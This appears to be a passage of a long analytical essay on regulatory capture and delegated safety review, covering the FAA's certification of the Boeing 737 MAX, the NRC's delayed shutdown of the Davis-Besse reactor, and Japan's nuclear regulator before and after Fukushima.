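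Not everyone at Boeing who approved MCAS understood it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told investigators that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted slowly. FAA offices also communicated poorly, so different offices saw different parts of the system. Commercial pressure helps explain why Boeing played down MCAS, but ignorance of the system and mistaken assumptions about pilots also contributed to its approval.

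### FAA specialists and their managers

In other cases FAA engineers knew about a problem and objected, but lost the argument to their managers. The clearest example is an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner. According to Michael Collins, who worked at the FAA for 29 years, a specialist warned that the aircraft's lithium-ion battery could cause an uncontrolled fire and proposed enclosing it in a steel box vented to the outside. Managers overruled the specialist and delegated the battery's certification to Boeing, whose unit members found that it complied. The FAA grounded the 787 after two battery failures in January 2013. The redesign that allowed it to fly again included a vented steel box.

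Collins says the FAA ignored concerns from at least 13 engineers, one pilot and four managers about the protection of the MAX's rudder controls. He also says the agency accepted a fuel-pump circuit on the MAX over an engineer's objection, though it had made Airbus change a similar installation on the A320neo before certification. If his account is right, the FAA held Airbus, the foreign applicant, to a stricter standard than Boeing.

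A manager can be right to overrule a specialist. The manager has to weigh one engineer's worry against the cost of a redesign and the views of others, and an engineer responsible for fuel pumps may give too little weight to anything else. Neither MAX crash involved the rudder or the fuel pump. The battery case is stronger evidence because events tested the specialist's prediction.

FAA rules also openly allowed the agency to consider cost. The MAX lacked a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings so that pilots know what to deal with first. The rules for new designs would have required one, but they permit exceptions for updated aircraft where a change is impractical, and the FAA accepted Boeing's argument about the expense. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification complied with the regulations.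 If so, part of the fault lay in rules that let an old design avoid newer standards, and a braver reviewer could not have changed those rules alone.

The House Transportation Committee blames "regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires evidence that industry tried to shift policy and succeeded at the public's expense. There is good evidence of the attempt. In 2012 an advisory committee led by an FAA manager and industry trade groups called for much fuller use of delegation. Another committee that year concluded that the FAA should delegate a project completely "unless valid reasons exist" not to. The agency then adopted a plan for "full utilization" and worked with industry on a scorecard that tracked how far it had reduced its own involvement. But Congress had also asked for a review of the certification process, so the push for speed did not come from industry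 alone. The harm to the public is harder to measure, because nobody knows how the FAA would have handled the MAX under the old system.

### Surveys before the reform

Two surveys suggest that these disputes were not isolated. In November 2016, during the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its unit members. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. Boeing had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem in an internal survey, but people who had experienced pressure may have been more likely to respond.

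The FAA's own aviation safety staff made similar complaints in a survey that a contractor conducted in late 2019 and followed with focus groups in early 2020. Of those who responded, 49% thought the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% thought it delegated too much, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report problems. Staff in the certification service were more critical than the rest, with 54% objecting to how the agency delegated and 56% saying that outside influence was affecting safety.

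One employee described companies that "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". The survey followed two disasters and months of criticism, which probably made staff more pessimistic. It also measured opinions about the agency rather than particular decisions. But the complaint that companies appealed to the engineers' superiors matches the disputes Collins described, most of which began years earlier.

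### Officials who move between the FAA and industry

Some of the managers at the top of that chain had worked for the industry or later did. Ali Bahrami, who led the FAA office responsible for large aircraft and co-chaired the 2012 advisory committee, left to become a vice-president of the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body. He returned to the FAA in 2017 as its head of aviation safety. According to Dostert, Bahrami thought the engineers in the Seattle certification office were too conservative, and the FAA set up the separate office for Boeing partly to keep them from slowing Boeing's projects. Dostert may be right about the purpose, but if Bahrami held these views, he held them before he worked for the trade body.

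The Senate Commerce Committee's 2020 report found several former senior FAA managers who dealt with their old colleagues on behalf of private employers. One retired in 2016 and became a director at Southwest, responsible for regulatory compliance. An FAA manager who oversaw Southwest confirmed that the two had worked together and still had a personal relationship.

Southwest bought 88 used aircraft between 2013 and 2017 and put them into service on deficient paperwork. Inspectors repeatedly warned their managers over several years, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying before the airline had finished inspecting them. Another retired FAA manager had been an executive at the company that carried out the deficient review. These connections gave officials a reason to be lenient, but the report does not compare Southwest with airlines that employed no former officials. Its evidence therefore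 cannot separate the effect of friendship from the general deference to operators that its witnesses described, and is weaker than the patent data on later jobs.

### The case for delegation

The best argument for delegation is the safety record. In the 20 years before 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95%. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, over about 90 million flights. Throughout those years, manufacturers' employees did most of the detailed checking. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Regulators in other countries also delegate.

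Delegation also lets people who know the product make decisions. A Boeing engineer who has worked on a flight-control system for years can find faults that an FAA generalist would miss, as the unit members' questions about MCAS show. If the FAA did everything itself with 25 engineers, manufacturers would wait much longer for approval, and airlines would keep older aircraft in service, including some without the latest safety equipment. The FAA argued that the ODA programme would improve safety by freeing its staff for more critical tasks.

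However, the record supports delegation in general better than it supports the version Boeing joined in 2009. Most airliners flying in the 2010s were designed before then. Collins points out that the FAA certified the successful Boeing 757, 767 and 777 with fewer engineers of its own, who directly oversaw the company's designees. The FAA certified two large aircraft under the new arrangement, the 787 and the MAX, and later grounded both. Two aircraft are too few to prove that the arrangement caused the failures, especially as both relied on technology that was difficult to assess.

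### What the 2020 act changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation but restored parts of the older system, and it repealed a plan that would have let manufacturers certify their own designs.

- The FAA must approve the individuals whom a company selects as unit members, instead of leaving the choice to the company.
- It must assign them safety advisers from its own staff, whom they can contact directly.
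- Supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate work on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Employees of manufacturers and their suppliers gained federal whistleblower protection.

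The act also barred the FAA from paying its employees bonuses for meeting manufacturers' certification schedules. Dostert had said that executives' bonuses included such incentives.

The disclosure rule addresses the MCAS failure most directly, because Boeing could no longer answer that nobody had required it to share the test result. Direct contact with an FAA adviser lets a unit member raise a doubt without first asking the company. The ban on interference covers only "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as harassment or threats, and giving members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The company still decides pay and promotions, and it would be hard to prove that a poor pay rise or a missed promotion was interference of either kind.

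Richard Kucera, an engineer who led part of the ODA unit at the engine maker GE Aviation, described this kind of pressure only months after the act passed. He had found 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new engine that the company had to correct before it could proceed. In March 2021, by his account, GE put him on a "coaching plan" with a threat of dismissal. It also wanted to make him responsible for getting another engine through inspections that he was supposed to judge for the FAA. The plan referred to "performance issues". An employer can legitimately criticise an employee's work, so retaliation through appraisals is difficult to distinguish from ordinary management.

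### Interviews with 32 people

Between May and July 2021, the FAA office overseeing Boeing interviewed 32 of the company's staff about their independence. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, 35% voiced concerns about undue influence. One said he was called into meetings where a company expert would tell him that his position was flawed and that he could approve the item without involving the FAA. He said he often had to stand up to this. Another said that the company exploited uncertainty about whether a part met the standard in order to keep deliveries on schedule.

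Thirty-five per cent of 32 is about 11 people, in a unit that had roughly 1,400 members at the time. If the FAA chose the 32 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 52%, or about 290 to 720 people. The sample is too small to show whether pressure had fallen since Boeing's 2016 survey found 39%. If the choice was random, though, the result does rule out a very rare problem. If only one member in 20 had concerns, the chance of finding 11 among 32 would be less than one in a million.

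If the FAA instead chose people it expected to complain, the percentage can't be generalised to the other members, though the detailed accounts would still be evidence of how pressure worked. Fear could also have lowered the percentage, since the interviewees had to speak to a government official about their employer. The FAA recognised these limits and planned an anonymous, independent survey of all 1,400 members. It also told Boeing that the company's culture appeared to make it harder for unit members to communicate openly with the agency.

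### The record since the act

The act required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its ODA unit. After more than 250 interviews, the panel reported 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, which reduced opportunities for interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who loses work in a downturn. The ban on interference hardly covers these milder pressures.

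On 5 January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, a plug filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and that nobody had recorded the removal. In 2025 the Board attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's inspections and audits.

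The accident is poor evidence against delegation in particular, because government inspectors had also approved the aircraft. Since 2019 the FAA, rather than Boeing's unit, had issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, the document that clears an individual aircraft to fly. The inspectors could not see that bolts were missing behind the finished cabin wall, and no record gave them a reason to look. Taking a task away from the applicant's employees removes their conflict of interest, but government inspectors still depend on the applicant's records.

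After the accident the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The limit probably put more pressure on Boeing than any fine, since the company receives most of an aircraft's price on delivery. It also removed some of the reward for rushing, because working faster could not raise production above the limit.

Fines have been small by comparison. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million to settle cases that included undue pressure on unit members. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The whole proposed fine was about what Boeing would have owed Southwest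 on three aircraft under the simulator clause. But the case suggests that at least one unit member was willing to refuse, and that the FAA found out about the pressure.

Criminal enforcement was larger, but it concerned deception of the FAA rather than pressure on reviewers. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement. In 2025 it dropped the prosecution in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and investments, and a judge dismissed the case that November.

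Boeing has kept most of its delegated powers. In 2022 the FAA renewed the company's authorization for three years instead of the five Boeing had requested, and in 2025 it renewed it for another three, until 2028. In late September 2025, two weeks after proposing the $3.1 million fine, the FAA began letting Boeing's unit issue some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 again. The unit and FAA inspectors would issue certificates in alternate weeks, much as state and federal examiners take turns examining American banks. If the FAA publishes how many defects each group finds, outsiders will be able to compare Boeing's employees with government inspectors on nearly identical aircraft.

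## Davis-Besse: a nuclear regulator weighs a shutdown against its cost

The engineers who review American reactors are civil servants, unlike the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX. They work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress set up to be independent of the industry and the president. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the lid of Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down. The owner objected, partly because of the cost, and the NRC let the reactor run for almost seven more weeks. After it stopped, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the lid as far as a thin inner lining.

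### The NRC's design and its money

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, describes the agency's close alliance with electricity companies and a friendly congressional committee. In the early 1970s critics accused the agency of hiding engineers' doubts about emergency cooling and intimidating staff who disagreed. Congress abolished the agency and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

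Several rules protected the NRC's decisions from pressure, at least until a series of changes that began in 2024. The president appoints the five commissioners, with the Senate's approval, for five-year terms that end in different years. No more than three may belong to one party, and the law allows the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Resident inspectors work at every operating plant and may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. An employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which managers must consider and answer in writing.

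Since 1990 the law has required the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. In fiscal year 2004 fees covered about $546 million of its $626 million budget, or 87%, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Reactor owners pay an annual fee and an hourly charge for individual reviews and inspections.

Reactor owners fund the NRC differently from the way polluting factories in Gujarat paid their auditors. Congress sets the NRC's total budget, and the agency divides the bill among its licensees. A reactor owner cannot take its fees to another regulator, as an American bank can, so the NRC loses almost no money by refusing an owner's request. If one of the 104 licensed reactors closed for good, the others would each pay roughly 1% more.

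The companies that fund the NRC have a reason to want a smaller agency, and they can ask Congress for one. In 1998 Pete Domenici, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the NRC's budget, thought the agency was too adversarial towards the industry. He later said he had told its chairman, Shirley Jackson, that he would cut the budget by a third unless the agency changed. Licensees covered nearly all of the budget, so most of the savings would have gone to them rather than to taxpayers. Congress did not make a cut of that size, but the threat gave NRC managers a reason to show that they were easing the burden on industry.

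The NRC collects fees but still depends on Congress, because it cannot spend them without an appropriation. The agency posted a notice on its *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002* page that it had ceased normal operations during a lapse in appropriations.

In 1999 the NRC closed the office that studied operating experience at reactors, to gain efficiency. In 2000 it adopted a lighter oversight system that focused inspectors on the equipment most important to safety. It might have done both even without Domenici, since plants had become more reliable and there was a good case for spending less time on trivial violations. By 2001 one of the agency's official performance goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden".

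### From the bulletin to the cavity

The lid of a reactor like Davis-Besse is a steel cap about six inches thick, known as the vessel head. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through it and guide the control rods. The cooling water inside contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so the underside of the head has a stainless steel lining. In early 2001 the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles instead of along them. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside could eject the nozzle and let the cooling water escape.

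On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin about these cracks to the owners of all 69 American reactors of this type. It asked the owners of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting longer would be safe. The NRC's Inspector General found that the staff had chosen the date for practical reasons (report reproduced in Arora 2013, *Davis-Besse*). Owners could inspect only with the reactor off, and five months gave them time to book scarce specialists or use a planned shutdown. The deadline was therefore already a compromise between safety and cost, and staff later had trouble explaining why 31 December was any safer than 1 January.

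FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, replied on 4 September that it would wait for its next refuelling, planned for the end of March 2002. It cited the expense of an extra shutdown, a possible effect on Ohio's winter electricity supply and the difficulty of finding inspectors and equipment. It also said that a separate inspection would expose workers to more radiation. Some of these harms would have fallen on the public or the workers, so the NRC could not dismiss all the objections as attempts to protect profit.

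By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 reactors without an agreed inspection date. The NRC had given one other reactor, D.C. Cook Unit 2, a 19-day extension because it had already been shut down for part of the year. Inspections of six reactors of the same make as Davis-Besse had found cracks in all six, including the dangerous kind in three.

On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent a draft shutdown order to his superior. In the cover memo he wrote that nobody could assure adequate protection of the public without the inspections, and that running the plant beyond 31 December was unacceptable. The commissioners received the draft on 21 November.

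At the end of the month NRC officials told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether it could offer anything to change their minds. The next day the company proposed to shut down by 16 February, lower the reactor's temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days.

After the February shutdown, workers found three cracked nozzles, about as badly damaged as NRC staff had predicted. They also removed roughly 900 pounds of boric acid from the head, and on 7 March they discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only the lining, less than a third of an inch thick, still held in the cooling water. It was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had bulged and started to crack. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed, but warned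 that the estimate was very uncertain.

### How much did the cost count?

In his report of 30 December 2002, the Inspector General concluded that the desire to lessen the financial impact on FirstEnergy had driven the delay "in large part". He also thought the NRC had come to expect absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The staff could not get that proof without an inspection, which required a shutdown.

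The Commission rejected almost all of this. Its chairman, Meserve (2003), replied on its behalf in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He wrote that the NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. The bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame staff for corrosion that nobody knew about, especially as the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about the cracks.

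The Inspector General's office stood by its report but softened the accusation. One of its investigators told ENR, an engineering magazine, that the report did not say the staff had given too much weight to money or sacrificed public safety. Both sides accepted that the staff had heard about the costs, but they disagreed about whether those costs had influenced the judgement that waiting was safe.

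The timing suggests that they may have. The director changed his position within about two weeks, and FirstEnergy's offer did little to make the reactor safer. One NRC official described the measures as "window dressing", because a slightly cooler reactor would hardly slow the cracks over seven weeks. Staff valued the promise to assign an operator to the emergency cooling, but they wrongly believed that the operator would have no other duties. Meserve replied that the NRC had soon cleared up the misunderstanding and that it had not affected the risk assessment. The other possible safety reasons for the director's change were the earlier shutdown date, which did shorten the exposure, and the staff's continuing analysis of crack growth.

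Although the agreement was unanimous, GAO reported that some staff were still worried about letting the reactor run. But none told managers that the cracks were probably bad enough to eject a nozzle. A reviewer can doubt that a reactor is safe without being able to say that an accident is likely.

The director also told the Inspector General that he lacked a legal basis for the order and had therefore never intended to issue it. Meserve wrote that no senior colleague remembered the director expressing doubts about the legal basis, and the NRC's lawyers had approved the draft. If the director did have these doubts, they had little to do with FirstEnergy's finances. An order would also have drawn attention, because the NRC had forced an operating plant to close only once, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

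GAO found nothing in the NRC's records that could settle the question. The agency had kept no minutes of the meeting where it made the decision, and it did not send FirstEnergy a written explanation until December 2002, when everyone involved already knew about the cavity.

### What the risk estimate left out

The NRC's calculation had three steps.

- The chance that a nozzle would crack and cause a serious loss of cooling water was about 1 in 50 per year.
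- If that happened, the chance that the reactor core would suffer damage was about 1 in 370, a figure that FirstEnergy supplied. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 per year.
- The extra operation would last only seven weeks, so the NRC reduced the yearly figure in proportion and arrived at about 5 in a million. (The multiplication actually gives closer to 7 in a million.)

The suspected cracks roughly doubled the estimated yearly risk of core damage at Davis-Besse while the reactor ran.

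GAO and the NRC disagreed about which of these numbers to compare with the agency's limits. Under its guidelines, the NRC generally refused any change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk of core damage. GAO used the yearly figure, which was more than five times the limit. NRC (2004) objected that the agency had never considered a full year of operation, and that seven weeks of extra risk, averaged over a year, came to half the limit.

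A shorter exposure carries less risk, as the NRC said, but averaging the risk over a year could justify almost any danger that was brief enough. Another NRC guideline, for relaxing a reactor's operating limits, avoided this problem by capping the total added probability at 5 in 10 million. The agency's own estimate for Davis-Besse was ten times that cap. NRC officials answered that they had sometimes allowed much higher risks at other plants.

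More seriously, the estimate covered only nozzles breaking off and left out corrosion of the head. Three professors of nuclear engineering who advised GAO thought the staff should have anticipated this corrosion, because leaking boric acid had corroded reactor parts in the United States and France. They also criticised the NRC for not calculating how uncertain its estimate was. They thought the margin of error would probably have been so wide that the estimate was of little use.

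A rough calculation shows how much the case for a shutdown depended on the risk estimate. During a routine refuelling, FirstEnergy spent about $550,000 a day on replacement electricity, so a separate month-long shutdown would have cost about $16 million. If the chance of core damage was 5 in a million, the shutdown was worth that money only if such an accident would cost more than about $3 trillion. If instead the corroded head had a one-in-ten chance of bursting in those seven weeks, with the same 1 in 370 chance of core damage afterwards, the break-even cost falls to about $60 billion. An official who trusted the first estimate could honestly have considered the shutdown wasteful.

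NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, argued that the cracks vindicated the staff who had drafted the order, while Meserve cited them to defend waiting. Meserve had the better argument about nozzle ejection, the danger the staff had analysed. But an inspection can also reveal faults that nobody included in the analysis, as this one did. Any calculation based only on known risks omits that benefit, including one used to set the threshold for ordering another test.

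### False statements and missed signs

FirstEnergy had based its case for waiting largely on its inspections of the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000. But workers had not removed all the acid deposits in 2000, because the restart schedule limited their time, and company records wrongly indicated that they had finished. The NRC's task force later found that the company's answers to the bulletin did not match what it had discovered. The NRC said accurate answers might have led it to the damage a few months sooner. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

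As with the 737 MAX, false information lowered the reviewers' estimate of the danger, but the NRC's resident inspectors had seen warning signs themselves. Between late 1998 and May 2001, FirstEnergy cleaned boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times, which it had seldom needed to do before. Acid and rust repeatedly clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. A company official said he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head in 2000, though the inspector did not remember them.

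The inspectors did not know what these signs meant. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, explains that in 1993 the industry and the agency judged severe corrosion of the head unlikely because they expected someone to notice a leak first. The regional office was short of staff and considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors. Under the oversight system of 2000, inspectors could no longer include problems of minor significance in their reports, and the leak was well within the permitted rate. Lighter oversight made the signs harder for headquarters to see, but nobody had acted when inspectors reported some of them under the old system.

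In 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis that FirstEnergy had commissioned for a dispute with its insurer. The analysis concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, which would have given inspectors much less chance of catching it. This contradicted FirstEnergy's own earlier account, and the rust that clogged the filters from 1999 better fits the NRC's estimate that the cavity took at least four years to form.

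### Did the scrutiny of the 1970s make reactors safer?

Davis-Besse is evidence that the NRC could be too accommodating, but the industry's older complaint is that it was too slow. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to assess each reactor's environmental effects itself. Licensing stopped for 18 months. Operating licence reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before the ruling and 82 months for those whose owners applied after it. Critics blame such delays for part of the rise in construction costs.

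Benson tested whether the delays had made reactors any safer. For each month from 1984 to 2020, he counted the reports that owners must send the NRC after a safety problem, such as an unplanned shutdown or a failed safety system. He then compared 115 reactors at the same point in time, adjusting for differences including age, size, builders' experience and state politics.

Reactors with longer operating-licence reviews had fewer problems. Each 1% increase in review time was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports, and the result held under several changes to the statistical model. At that rate, the increase in review time from 21 to 82 months corresponds to about 42% fewer reports.

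Other kinds of scrutiny showed no such benefit. Longer reviews of construction permits were not associated with fewer problems, and neither were more amendments to an owner's safety documents. State governments that intervened in licensing cases seem to have caused delay without improving safety. A typical increase in their involvement was associated with operating-licence reviews about 9% longer, but not with fewer problems afterwards. Benson suspects that many states objected to a reactor's location, or to nuclear power in general, rather than to faults in the design.

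He does not claim to have proved that longer reviews caused the improvement. Owners applied for operating licences while they were still building, so a long review could partly reflect slow construction, though the result held when he adjusted for building time. Most of the reported problems were minor, so having fewer of them does not necessarily mean a lower risk of a meltdown. Still, the finding is evidence that the heavier scrutiny was not pure waste. He does not try to assess whether it was worth the cost.

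### What changed after 2002

After the discovery, the NRC set up a task force that made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. The agency required owners to examine vessel heads more thoroughly and trained its inspectors to recognise the effects of boric acid. It kept Davis-Besse closed until March 2004. By then the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, roughly 40 times the estimated cost of replacement power for a month-long inspection.

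These measures dealt with corrosion better than with the way the NRC had made its decision. GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, and a method for detecting when an owner was starting to put production ahead of safety. In 2004 the NRC rejected both. It argued that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should decide the rest after consulting their experts. It also said that judging a company's attitude to safety was too subjective and came too close to managing the company. The NRC later softened its position on the second recommendation, and one of its fact sheets lists changes meant to help it recognise sooner when an owner has stopped putting safety first.

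The Commission had already accepted part of the Inspector General's criticism. Meserve agreed that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering, and he told the agency's top official to keep both mistakes from recurring.

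## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

Japan separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion in 2012, after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. The United States had done so in 1975. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's power supply, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had answered to a safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced that agency, and its commissioners are harder to dismiss than those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were in 2001. The NRA has refused one reactor, but it also approved an earthquake estimate that a utility had rigged.

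### A safety agency inside the ministry

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Like other Japanese civil servants, NISA officials usually changed posts every few years, often within the same ministry. An official who demanded expensive changes at a reactor might next work for people in the ministry who wanted it running.

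Senior officials could also hope for a job in the industry after they retired, because Japanese ministries had long helped retiring officials get jobs at the companies they oversaw. The practice is known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 METI disclosed that 68 of its former officials had taken posts at electricity companies over the previous 50 years. One of them, Toru Ishida, had headed the ministry's energy agency until 2010. He became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011 and resigned that April.

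Sixty-eight officials taking industry jobs over 50 years is not many for a large ministry. But when the ministry itself found the jobs, they depended more on its good relations with the whole industry than on one official's favours to one firm. Comparing individual officials, which revealed bias among American patent examiners, would largely miss any bias that arose this way.

Frequent moves also made it hard for officials to become experts. NISA relied on utilities and reactor makers for much of its technical knowledge, so the applicants often understood safety questions better than the reviewers.

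### What the parliamentary commission found

In December 2011 the Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed a ten-member commission with the power to demand documents. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) draws on more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

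In the 1960s engineers designed the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi to withstand a ground acceleration of 265 gal, a little over a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Stricter guidelines came out in 2006, and the regulator, NISA, told utilities to check their existing plants against them. In 2008 the plant's operator, TEPCO, submitted an interim report on one reactor, in which it assumed 600 gal and declared the plant safe. NISA accepted the report, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important items. The full checks were due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided on its own to postpone them until January 2016. It already knew that many parts needed strengthening, but by March 2011 it had strengthened nothing in the three oldest reactors, and NISA had not made it do the work.

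NISA was just as passive about tsunamis. From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had prepared nothing for this, but gave it no specific instructions. It published no assessment and kept no records, so outsiders had no information on which to base an objection. It adopted a method for estimating wave heights from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers without checking that it was valid. The commission found that power companies had been improperly involved in choosing the method.

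NISA told the utilities that they did not need to consider a station blackout, the loss of all power at a plant, because it was improbable and other safeguards existed. It then asked the utilities to write the report explaining why they did not need to consider one. The commission had to use its legal powers to get proof of this, because NISA had failed to answer several requests.

The utilities also worked to keep the rules loose. Since 1991 they had decided for themselves how to prepare for severe accidents. When the regulators began to favour binding rules in 2010, the utilities lobbied hard through their trade body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, to delay the change. They wanted to avoid rebuilding existing reactors and feared that new rules would help people who sued them.

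NISA had its own reason to hesitate, because it had long maintained that Japan's reactors were safe and stricter requirements would imply that it had been wrong. In the threshold rule, this adds to *D*, what the reviewer loses by rejecting a claim, because doubt about one reactor extends to every earlier approval. The pressure would exist even if nobody lobbied, and it grows with each approval.

### Was it capture?

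The commission used the phrase "regulatory capture", but attributed the capture to the regulators' lack of expertise. Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition requires a deliberate effort by the industry. The lobbying after 2010 meets that definition, but the postponed earthquake checks are a less clear case, because TEPCO missed a deadline and NISA allowed it to, which could have been neglect.

The direction of influence is also unclear. The commission accused TEPCO of manipulating its regulators, but also of obeying METI and relying on it. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a review ten years after the disaster, quotes the commission's description of TEPCO's governance as "bureaucratic, lacking autonomy and a sense of responsibility". That description fits poorly with the idea that TEPCO controlled the state. Richard Samuels, an American political scientist,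 had argued in the 1980s that Japan's government and energy companies bargained over policy and depended on each other's consent. On that view, NISA was lenient partly because successive governments had wanted nuclear power for energy security since the oil crises of the 1970s. Protecting a regulator only from companies would not remove that pressure from government.

Other scholars objected to the chairman's preface, which called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to obedience, groupism and a reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, a specialist in Japanese politics, replied that blaming culture lets individuals escape responsibility. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, excerpted in the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics / 特集*, pointed out that Japan has historically attributed both its successes and its failures to the same cultural traits.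 The Onagawa plant also complicates both the cultural explanation and the one that blames the regulator. It was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and had the same regulator, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. TEPCO's own decisions therefore mattered as well as NISA's weakness.

*Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four inquiries into the accident, found that each sponsor expected the other inquiries to be biased, and that this suspicion affected the choice of members and methods. One of the Diet commission's ten members was the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi. In 2003 he had called Hamaoka, a plant southwest of Tokyo, the most dangerous nuclear power station in Japan, according to The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data*. His presence may have made the commission more critical,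 but it does not change the fact that deadlines were missed and that NISA asked the utilities to write the report.

### The rules of 2012

The Diet passed the law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in June 2012, shortly before the Diet's own commission reported. Most of the rules below come from that law, the *Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority*, as translated by the NRA (2012).

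- **Legal status.** The NRA is a commission of five attached to the Environment Ministry, not to METI. The chairman and commissioners exercise their authority independently.
- **Appointment.** The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and may reappoint them. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator or an industry association may serve.
- **Removal.** The prime minister must dismiss a commissioner who takes such a job, goes bankrupt or receives a prison sentence. To dismiss one for incapacity or misconduct, he must hear the NRA's opinion and obtain the consent of both houses.
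- **Outside interests.** Commissioners may not be politically active or do other paid work without permission. The NRA must publish rules on research donations from nuclear operators.
- **Openness.** The act requires thorough disclosure of the NRA's information. The NRA broadcasts its regular meetings online.
- **Time.** The act sets no deadline for a review, unlike the recent American rules.
- **Money.** The NRA's budget comes from the state, partly through a tax on electricity sales. A refusal does not cost it a client.

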